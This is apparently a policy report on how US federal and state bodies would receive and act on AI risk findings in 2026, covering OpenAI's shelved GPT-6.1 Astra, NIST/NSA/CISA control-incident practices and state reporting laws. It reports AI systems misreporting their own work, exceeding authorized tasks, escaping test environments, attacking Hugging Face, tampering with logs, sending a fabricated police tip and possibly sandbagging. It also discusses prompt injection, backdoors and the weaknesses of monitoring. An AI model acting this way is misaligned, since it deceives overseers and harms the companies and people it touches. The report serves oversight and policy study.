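The drawbacks are greater for biology. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen can resemble weapons research, especially if a military or intelligence agency does it in secret. In 2024, the Biden White House asked for safeguards to ensure that no one mistook classified biological tests for an offensive program. Academic biologists might also be less willing to help a weapons laboratory than a standards agency.

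The administration did not adopt Kratsios's suggestion as a general rule. CAISI kept the lead on biological and chemical tests, and it also leads under the agreements it signed with developers in May 2026. CAISI deals with the developer, while the Department of Energy and other agencies lend their experts through TRAINS.

This seems a sensible compromise for testing, but it could change quickly. Horizon thinks the national laboratories could plausibly take over some of CAISI's evaluations if CAISI's role shrinks, and several bills in Congress would make the Energy Department an evaluator by law. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, expects AI to have a "Mythos moment" in biology soon, when a model's abilities force the government to react. Many people doubt that. If he is right, Horizon expects the offices that have traditionally handled biological incidents to become more prominent. Those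 offices have had little part in testing models so far.

### What would happen to a report

The table traces what would probably happen if a developer concluded next month that its unreleased model could help a trained team design a new biological weapon, and compares this with a nuclear finding. "Required" means that federal law or a presidential order mandates the step. "Customary" means that companies or agencies have taken the step before or have agreed to, but could decline. "Unknown" means that no known public document establishes who would take the step, or whether anyone would.

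| Step | Biological or chemical finding | Nuclear finding |
|---|---|---|
| Developer strengthens safeguards or delays release | Customary | Customary; the Atomic Energy Act may require it if the model gives out weapon designs |
| Developer tells CAISI or Energy | Customary | Customary |
| Government experts test the model | Customary, through CAISI and TRAINS | Customary, through Energy |
| One agency makes the final judgment | Unknown | Customary, by Energy |
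| The result reaches the president's advisers | Unknown; required of the testers until June 2026 | Unknown; required of Energy until June 2026 |
| Health and security agencies prepare for an attack | Unknown | Unknown |
| The government restricts the model | Unknown | Unknown, though it could ask a court for an injunction |
| The FBI investigates a person suspected of building the weapon | Required | Required |
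| Developer tells the public | Customary, in a system card | Unknown; the details could be classified |

The early steps would probably go well if the developer had an agreement with CAISI. CAISI staff would ask for the model, perhaps with the safeguards removed, and invite biologists from NIH and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help test it. A company without an agreement might call the FBI instead. An agent could refer the call to the right scientists, but the company would have no suspect to report.

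If the government's experts agreed with the developer's finding, CAISI could recommend that the company keep the model private. The company would probably comply, but CAISI could not require it to. Health officials might want to know which vaccines or drugs would still work, but they would need details that CAISI had promised the developer to keep confidential. A White House official would presumably have to settle the matter. After Mythos, the Treasury, Commerce and several White House offices all took on some of that role, and none of them is an obvious choice to settle a dispute about viruses.

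Commerce could send another export-control letter, as it did to Anthropic in June. The legal argument might be stronger this time, since foreign military programs have an obvious use for a new biological weapon. However, a letter limited to foreign users would not cover an American who wanted to start an epidemic at home, and this time the developer might be able to separate foreign users from American ones, which Anthropic could not do in June.

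The developer would be the first to learn of a nuclear or biological finding, and it would have no known federal duty to report the test result. For a nuclear finding, the Energy Department could judge the evidence and the attorney general could ask a court to act on it. For a biological finding, CAISI and its partners could judge the evidence together. The FBI could compel the developer to produce records only if it suspected a crime. The Commerce Department might be able to cut off foreign users. None of the six bodies that share responsibility for biological risk could order the developer to keep the model from Americans.

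## Misalignment found before anyone is harmed

In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model misreported its own work and went beyond the tasks that testers had authorized. A model that could help design a virus is dangerous mainly because of what its users might do, but Astra misbehaved when its users meant no harm. OpenAI caught this misalignment before any customer had the model, so there was no victim to report it.

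### What OpenAI found and who decided

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It had built the model for ChatGPT and for Codex, its programming tool, to handle complex tasks with less human help. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

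These faults make each other worse. Suppose a pharmacy asks such a model to correct the stock list in a practice copy of its ordering system. The model finds a way into the live system, orders medicine without asking, and then reports that it touched only the practice copy. The pharmacist could have canceled the order after an honest report, but would now have to search the system's logs to find it, with no particular reason to look.

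The model had also become less likely to stop before a task is complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. The same training may have produced both the improvement and the faults, but OpenAI had not established the cause when it announced its decision.

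The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations, but does not name them. How worrying that is depends on how well GPT-6 Astra behaved, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated hacking exercises that Britain's AI Security Institute ran on GPT-6 Astra. The model carried out an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then took it anyway.

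The institute ran these exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model might have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. OpenAI and the institute used different tests, so both results can be right. But a federal agency that received a misalignment warning would need its own tests, because the developer's choice of test can make a model look better or worse than its predecessor.

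OpenAI seems to have decided alone to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. None of the press accounts mentions a government request like the one that delayed GPT-5.6 in June. The Free Press Journal calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will still use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, after it looks for the cause of the faults and uses further training to reward correct behavior.

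No known public account names a federal body that OpenAI told before the announcement. CAISI could have known through its testing agreement with the company, and the NSA could have known if OpenAI had offered the model for the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409. Neither had a right to be told. The review covers only hacking ability, so nobody would have been responsible for noticing that GPT-6.1 Astra lied about its work.

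The review is also tied to a model's release, but the model can pose a risk before then. OpenAI wrote in its account of how it prepared GPT-6 Astra that a misaligned model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm without any malicious user, during internal development as well as public use. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra therefore protects customers, but OpenAI's staff and networks remain exposed for as long as the company works with the model.

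Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, petitioned a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. The petition concerned the company's training in general.

### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October, eighteen days after OpenAI's announcement, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA especially had in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. GPT-6.1 Astra, as OpenAI tested it, was close to the kind of system the agencies meant.

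The agencies count an agent's uninstructed actions as a control incident only if the actions are "significant". The limits that the agent breaks can be "explicit or implicit", so the company need not have written a rule against the action. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company.

The agencies do not define "significant". They expect each organization to write its own criteria and severity scores, and they list common severity scores as future work. As a result, two companies could reasonably classify the same behavior differently.

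The agencies compare their definition with the one Congress wrote for cybersecurity incidents at federal agencies.

| | Cybersecurity incident (federal statute) | Control incident | Control near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | An event jeopardizes information or a computer system without lawful authority, or violates the law or a security or acceptable use policy | An AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits | An event creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident |
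| Place of the AI | Need not involve one | The AI is the source | The AI would be the source |
| Harm needed | No, an imminent threat is enough | No | No |
| Effect of an attacker's instructions | None | Actions the attacker directed do not count as uninstructed | The same, by implication |

An event in July 2026 shows why a separate definition is useful. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip that went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga. If nobody told the model to send the tip, this was a control incident. But sending a false tip does not involve breaking into the police department's computers, so a cyber response team would have had little to investigate.

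The statutory definition covers more than break-ins. An agent that ignored a company's rule against using the internet would meet it by violating a security policy, even if the agent never left the company's network. This has little effect on reporting by developers, because the definition applies to federal agencies' systems and the reporting law for infrastructure companies (CIRCIA) is narrower.

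### What goes to CISA and what goes to CAISI

The last three of the ten practices concern reporting. A developer should make any reports the law requires, then volunteer information to CAISI and the NSA security center. It should also notify everyone whose systems its agents compromised and share timelines and transcripts with them.

For now, developers have few legal duties. Some companies must report to other federal bodies because of their other lines of business, according to Mondaq.

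| What has happened | Who should be told | Whether the report is required |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber incident at a federal civilian agency | CISA | Yes |
| Serious cyber incident at an infrastructure company | CISA | Not until the CIRCIA rule takes effect, then within 72 hours |
| Cyber incident at a cleared defense contractor | Department of Defense | Yes, within 72 hours |
| Cyber incident important to investors in a listed company | Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes, within four business days of deciding that it is important |
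| Control incident or near-miss | CAISI and the NSA security center | No |

All the required reports concern cyber incidents. If OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra had found the same faults in December, only the last row might have applied. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents within 72 hours, but The Vanguard USA's description suggests that it too covers security incidents.

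CISA's reporting form would also capture little of what matters. The version it introduced in November includes questions on whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, according to MeriTalk, and it uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods. A developer could use the form to describe how an escaped agent broke in, but would have trouble explaining that it did so to get a missing file. The voluntary report to CAISI and the NSA leaves room for that explanation.

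Companies may still hesitate to write such a report. National Law Review notes that the agencies do not address legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court, and recommends planning investigations with counsel to preserve it. CISA can shield information that companies volunteer about infrastructure through its Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program, but the program would not obviously cover a document sent to CAISI or the NSA explaining a model's deceptive behavior. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so their lawyers might well prefer to report by phone rather than in writing.

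The Vanguard USA's account of the final practice, informing the public, goes further than National Law Review's. It describes developers sharing details "where appropriate, as early as feasible", which would cover a case like GPT-6.1 Astra. No rule required OpenAI to announce that case, and under either account the company decides whether to inform the public.

The agencies' advice on notifying victims also leaves the timing to developers, who have often been slow. The TechRadar article reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents broke into a government health system, and that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Many organizations delete logs after 90 days, so a victim notified this late may have no evidence left. The article's author sells security services to such victims and so has an interest in the argument,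 but the point about logs does not depend on that interest.

### Agents that leave a test environment

The October definition clearly covers the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, but it could have mattered more before the attack.

The agents had already taken administrator control of an internal service when OpenAI let the test continue on 27 June. Under the October practices, that was at least a near-miss and probably a control incident. OpenAI could have reported it to CAISI that week, two weeks before the attack, but only if it had recognized how significant the event was.

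Anthropic's breaches are harder to classify as control incidents. According to TechRadar, the models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake. A model that attacks a real company as part of the exercise may be trying to follow its operator's instructions. The agencies' examples of control incidents include agents "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error", which suggests that they would count these breaches. A company that wanted to avoid the label could argue that the model's operator had directed the attack.

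### A model that deceives its testers

The definition becomes much harder to apply when a model lies to its testers and does nothing else.

There is a good argument that a model giving false answers in a test is a control incident, because the answers compromise one of the main ways a developer keeps the model under human oversight. A control incident does not have to affect anyone outside the developer, and the limit can be implicit, so the developer need not have told the model to be honest. GPT-6.1 Astra's false accounts of its own work would count under this reading.

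The argument against starts from the word "actions". The agencies define agents as systems that carry out actions in an environment, usually with tools. A model that answers questions in a chat window may not be an agent, and a wrong answer may not be an action in the sense they intended. All their examples of control incidents outside hacking involve some effect on the world, such as a payment or a message to an outsider. A developer would also have to decide whether the lies were significant, with no common scale for judging that.

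Such a case fits the near-miss category better, because a model that hides what it has done creates a foreseeable risk of a real incident later. The wording is still awkward, because a near-miss is "an occurrence" and the warning about GPT-6.1 Astra was statistical. The model was deceptive more often than its predecessor across many tests, possibly without any single test coming close to a disaster. The British institute's results for GPT-6 Astra raise the same problem. That model's simulated attacks compromised no real system, but the institute still considered them failures to follow instructions.

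Still, a cautious developer could now plausibly read the wording as covering a deceptive model and report it as a near-miss, while a reluctant one could plausibly conclude that it had nothing to report. The definitions Raunak and Cihon proposed in May would not have allowed a deceptive model to be reported as a near-miss.

Some of the agencies' technical advice fits cases of deception better than their definition does. They recommend that people verify the key facts of an incident and that developers cross-check them with models from a different family, which matters if the account comes from the model under investigation. CyberScoop reports that they also warn companies against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because their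 agents produce more data than people can read.

The agencies' advice on recovery, which applies most directly to OpenAI's plans for the base model, is to avoid any retraining that would make bad behavior harder to detect. If OpenAI penalizes GPT-6.1 Astra each time a tester catches it lying, the model might learn to be honest, or it might learn which lies testers miss. Either outcome would improve its scores on the two evaluations it failed. An outside evaluator with different tests might be able to distinguish the two, which is a strong reason for OpenAI to give CAISI the retrained model even though no rule requires it.

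### An agent that an attacker has misled

Prompt injection is the use of hidden commands to mislead an AI agent, for instance into sending customer records to an outside address. The agencies treat both this and a backdoor planted in a model as attacks.

In the TechRadar article, the Mitiga executive calls this a blind spot, because the harm to a company that loses its data is the same whether or not an attacker instructed the agent. The distinction is still sensible, because the usual division of work between the FBI and CISA applies when there is a culprit, as there is in prompt injection. Combining these cases with uninstructed ones would also make it harder to learn why agents misbehave without being told to.

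A company may not know at first whether someone instructed its agent to misbehave or the agent acted on its own. On the first day, it may see only that the agent sent records to an unfamiliar address. To find out why, investigators need the pages the agent read and the reasoning that followed, and the agent's vendor may hold some of that. Some cases will also involve both causes. For example, a criminal's hidden instruction might ask for one file, and the agent might then turn off the company's logging on its own initiative to finish the job. A company that classified this as an ordinary attack might never report the tampering, which is the more alarming part, to CAISI.

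### What NIST's workshop found missing

NIST had begun work on these problems at its May workshop, where more than 400 people from government, companies, universities and civil society took part. NIST summarized the results in Internal Report 8621.

Participants identified gaps at almost every stage of a response, according to ExecutiveGov. Ordinary security monitoring covers networks, devices and accounts, so it may miss a change in a model's behavior or an agent's unauthorized action. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that has access to many services. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because a model can respond differently to the same input. This makes deception especially hard to investigate, since a single false answer might be a lie, an error or chance.

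The people who need the evidence often do not have it, because model developers, cloud companies and resellers may each hold part of the record. Participants wanted contracts that guarantee audit rights and prompt notice of incidents. MeriTalk reports that they also saw a conflict between keeping prompts and outputs for investigators and protecting the private information in them. NIST concluded that response procedures designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organizations apply them to AI.

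NIST's main guide to incident response, Special Publication 800-61, is meant for every organization's response team but covers only cybersecurity incidents, as Nelson (2026) explained in the workshop presentation *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*. Misalignment would fall under a possible second part of NIST's planned revision, on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, but NIST has not committed to producing that part.

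A small difference in wording could decide whether that part would help with early warnings. ExecutiveGov says it covers unintended actions that cause harm, which would exclude the GPT-6.1 Astra case. MeriTalk says it covers actions that "may cause harm", which would probably include that case. NIST says the scope will change with feedback, so this seems unsettled.

NIST's other plans include:

- a standing community of government, industry and academic experts on AI incidents;
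- a task group on agents' abilities, monitoring and containment, whose members also commented on the October practices;
- possible changes to its guides on keeping logs and sharing information about threats;
- exercises in which organizations rehearse an agent failure.

NIST set no deadlines for any of this.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), one of the workshop presentations, distinguished information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body when an event meets some standard. Despite its title, the agencies' ninth practice, "Notify Government", is closer to information sharing, because CAISI and the NSA receive only what a company chooses to send.

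### Whether these warnings now have an owner

The October practices are voluntary, but the case that they filled the gap is stronger than that suggests. Before October, a developer that found its model was deceptive could call CAISI if it happened to know the staff. The practices now name two recipients for reports, include a category for events without victims, and advise developers on what to include. They matter most for incidents that stay inside a company. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and estimates that the true number is over 80. By its count, about half reached an outside party. Nobody outside the companies could have reported the rest, so the government would hear of them only if the developer volunteered a report.

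The practices may also gain some force without a new law. National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and expects the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. If an insurer asks a developer how many control near-misses it had last year, the developer has to start counting them. A court might also ask why a company that harmed someone had not told CAISI about earlier warning signs.

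That pressure comes from insurers and judges, though, and mostly arrives after the harm. Neither CAISI nor the NSA can require a developer to send a report, and neither has a known duty to answer one by any date or to pass it on. The agencies did not publicly assign the final judgment to either office. The NSA would have the better claim to it if a model hid its hacking ability, but CAISI would if a model lied about its work in a hospital, and the NSA would have little reason to be involved in that case.

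It is also unclear what CAISI would do with a report it believed. It could ask for the model, test it and advise the developer. It could perhaps tell other developers that a certain kind of training makes models less honest. That might be the most valuable result, but CAISI usually promises companies confidentiality, which could prevent it. Federal agencies that use an earlier version of the same model would want to know too.

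CAISI and the NSA security center therefore receive misalignment warnings, but still no government agency is responsible for handling them. The October practices are an improvement for a developer that wants help, as the evidence from September suggests OpenAI may sometimes, but they do little about a developer that would rather release the model.

OpenAI was the first to learn that GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive, and no federal law required it to tell anyone. It could judge the evidence best because it had the model and the test records, though CAISI could have formed its own view if OpenAI had given it access. No agency could have made OpenAI keep the model from American customers. Commerce might have tried another export-control letter, but it would have had difficulty claiming the military risk it cited in June for a model whose main fault was deceiving its users.

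## State laws that require incident reports

No federal law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack or the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. California has required developers of the largest models to report certain incidents since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The state offices that receive these reports may send them to federal agencies, which could then learn of incidents that no federal rule requires developers to disclose.

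### What SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. CalMatters (2025) reported that it would require developers to publish their disaster plans and would protect some employees as whistleblowers. The law also created the duty to report incidents.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A company can therefore have duties under the law before it releases anything, and an unreleased prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face can be covered. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

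All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under two further conditions.

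A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

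The loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause injury, but a single injury is enough. If an agent escaped its operator's control and shut off a hospital's ventilators, injuring one patient, the developer would have to report it. If the agent instead erased the hospital's billing records, the developer would probably have nothing to report unless the damage passed $1 billion. Most of what the October 2026 federal guidance counts as control incidents, including the billing agent that spends its company's money, would fall outside this category.

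Only the deception category requires no injury or damage. It covers deception that happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The first condition excludes the tests in which developers are most likely to catch a deceptive model. The exclusion makes some sense, because researchers design these tests to see whether a model will lie, and a report every time one does would be of little use.

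A developer would probably have to tell the state about a model that deliberately does badly on tests of weapons knowledge, even if nobody had been hurt. Those tests are designed to measure knowledge, not to elicit deception, and a model that hides what it knows could lead its developer to release it without the right safeguards.

### Deadlines, penalties and the laws in New York and Illinois

A California developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That could be a police force or, presumably, the FBI.

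The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

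New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as signed in December 2025, applied to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing and set its main threshold for harm at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that the final version is closer to California's law but keeps a much shorter reporting deadline. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same four categories of incident as SB 53, with the same conditions.

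Illinois also copied the four categories in SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026)). The law also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028 (Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*).

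| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred |
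| May pass reports to federal agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First annual summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack

SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Covino and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judged that the attack "likely falls below" the reporting thresholds of all three. They added that even a reportable incident would produce little more than a summary.

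The incident does not appear to fit the reporting categories that require harm. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the laws' definition of a catastrophic risk. But no injuries are known, and nothing made public suggests damage close to $1 billion.

The deception category is harder to judge. The agents' unauthorized message board and attempts to tamper with logs look like an effort to subvert monitoring. The exception for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI, because the agents were taking a test of hacking skill, not one designed to make them deceive their developer. Covino and colleagues may not have known about the logs, since they still listed basic facts, such as how long the agents had been loose, as open questions.

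OpenAI's best argument would be that the deception did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the agents were trying to pass a test and opened very little customer content. California could reply that hundreds of agents had cooperated in an attack that their developer did not notice for days, and that the next target might be a power grid. The law does not specify how much the risk must increase or who decides. The developer first judges whether the increase is large enough, and the state may never learn that the question arose.

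"Likely" therefore seems the right word. OpenAI might have filed a report anyway under a cautious reading, and the public would not necessarily know, because reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible. If the attack did qualify, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report it to New York and Illinois and until 4 August to report it to California. It announced its role on 21 July, so officials might have learned nothing new from a report on either schedule.

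An earlier report would have been more useful. If the warning signs that OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June had qualified as an incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, well before the attack. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. But a deadline does little if the developer does not realize it has an incident.

California could also hold OpenAI responsible under a rule that does not depend on the incident categories. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. If OpenAI broke its own framework by letting the test continue on 27 June, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI has billions of dollars in revenue, so a public finding that it broke its framework would probably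 hurt it more than the fine.

### Whether OpenAI had to report GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra hurt no one, so only the deception category could apply to its false accounts of its own work. Whether OpenAI had to report them depends on details it has not published.

A false account of finished work is deceptive, but it may not be an attempt to subvert monitoring. A model could falsely claim that it checked a file because it tends to give the answer a user wants, without trying to hide anything from a monitor. The exception applies if OpenAI saw the false accounts in tests built to provoke them, but not if it saw them in tests of whether the model could write software.

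OpenAI would then have to decide whether the behavior materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. False claims about a pharmacy's stock list probably would not, but a habit of concealing its actions is much more worrying in a model that can also attack well-defended computers.

Based on the published facts, GPT-6.1 Astra probably did not meet the threshold, though it came closer than the Hugging Face attack did in the categories that require harm. The federal near-miss category is broader, but reporting is voluntary, so OpenAI could have a case that federal agencies would like to hear about but that California does not require it to report.

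The table applies the categories, which are the same in all three states, to both cases.

| Category | Hugging Face attack | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of weights, with injury | No | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Right kind of conduct, far too little known harm | No |
| Loss of control, with injury | Loss of control, but no known injury | No injury |
| Deceiving the developer | Arguable; depends on the increase in risk | Probably not; depends on the tests and the increase in risk |

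### What a state office can do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer. It may also review reports from the public, so an outside researcher who found OpenAI's agents on a third party's server could file one. The office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center links to a portal where developers and the public can submit reports confidentially.

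The office or the state attorney general may then send a report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The law does not require them to send anything or specify which federal agency should receive a report. A California official with a report of a deceptive model would have to choose among CAISI, the NSA and CISA, just as an engineer at the company would. New York's office has similar discretion, but its law lists factors to weigh, including the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate with other agencies.

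Large developers must also send the office a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This may be the most valuable information California receives, because it does not depend on an incident. A summary from OpenAI in the spring of 2026 could have mentioned that agents in training were getting onto the internet, though the company could have left this out because it writes the summary and has to cover only catastrophic risks.

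The office would have difficulty judging the evidence. SB 53 gives it no right to test a model, obtain logs or question staff, and does not require it to employ anyone with the skills to do so. A cybersecurity center is a reasonable place to send a report of stolen weights, but working out why a model behaved deceptively takes different expertise. An emergency agency would probably have to ask CAISI for help, and CAISI would need the developer's permission to test the model.

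New York may be better equipped. Its new office can charge large developers for its running costs, which gives it a way to pay for specialists. The office can also write rules, and the law specifically lets it consider requiring more information after an incident. If the office uses that power, it could fix the main weakness Covino and colleagues identified.

None of these laws gives a state office power to order a developer to stop using a model. A presentation at NIST's May workshop warned governments against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond. It also warned against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. That is a fair objection to a 72-hour deadline, since a developer may need weeks to learn why its agents misbehaved. But developers can file amended reports, so the first report need not be complete.

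SB 53 did not require California to publish anything about these incidents during the law's first year. The office must publish annual reports from January 2027, with the information anonymized and combined. If only one developer reported an incident, the office might struggle to describe it without identifying the developer. The state's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of covered models and developers, but SB 53 does not require it to reconsider the categories of incident. New York and Illinois ask their offices to recommend changes to the whole law.

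SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority. This might not protect the OpenAI employees who told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the German wiki, since journalists are not on that list and the attack on a dormant website was not obviously a catastrophic danger.

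### The federal effort to override state laws

The Trump administration and some members of Congress want to replace state AI laws with a single national policy, or to stop states from enforcing their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

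Congress had not passed a replacement by the summer of 2026. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald. He presented the state laws as a way to build a national framework without the federal government. Because Illinois and New York adopted California's definitions, a developer faces nearly the same test in all three states, which weakens the argument that state reporting rules are a patchwork. The deadlines and recipients still differ, and a company that reports one incident to all three states has to notify four offices.

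California, New York and Illinois have each provided for developers to follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's. California's office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as the state's reporting rules, and developers can then choose to follow it instead. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates state law, so California could in principle make a voluntary federal standard binding on companies that opt into it. The October 2026 practices would have trouble qualifying because a company that follows them can still decide what to report. In New York, a developer using this option would have to send the state a copy of each federal report. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits.

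If federal law overrode these state laws, any loss in reporting would depend on what Congress put in their place. A national law could require developers to report directly to an agency that can test models, set one deadline, and cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack even when no one is injured. Such a law would be a clear improvement on three summaries sent to state offices that may or may not pass them on.

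If Congress or the courts removed the state reporting duties without replacing them, the government would lose the only known American rules that can require a developer to report a deceptive model before anyone is harmed. The immediate effect would be small, because neither of the 2026 cases clearly met the test for a required report. Losing the quarterly summaries, the enforceable safety frameworks and New York's power to ask for more information would probably matter more.

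## The Super Intelligence Force and proposals for a lead agency

A federal rule that replaced the state reporting laws would need an agency to receive the reports. President Trump has not chosen one. On 4 October 2026 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose jobs include reviewing how the government learns of AI incidents. Several members of Congress would rather settle at least part of the question by law.

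### Who runs the Force

Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August, leads the Force. His office coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, but has no power to regulate AI developers. Three other officials lead it with him. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael is chief technology officer at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor runs the government's human resources agency, the Office of Personnel Management. All four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

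The force's members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. The press has not published a complete list, so other departments may have seats. The table shows how the agencies that dealt with the 2026 cases relate to the force.

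| Body | Its part in the 2026 cases | Place in the Force |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, including CAISI | Tested models; imposed the June export controls | Not among the four leaders |
| CISA | Issued directives to civilian agencies; co-wrote the October practices | Not among the four leaders |
| FBI | Reportedly took Hugging Face's call | Not among the four leaders; linked through the Justice Department |
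| NSA | Decides which models are covered frontier models | Not among the four leaders, though Michael comes from its parent department |
| Energy | Has the experts on nuclear findings | Not among the four leaders |
| Treasury | Took Amazon's warning; runs Gold Eagle | Bessent is a member |
| FTC | Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Ferguson is one of the leaders |

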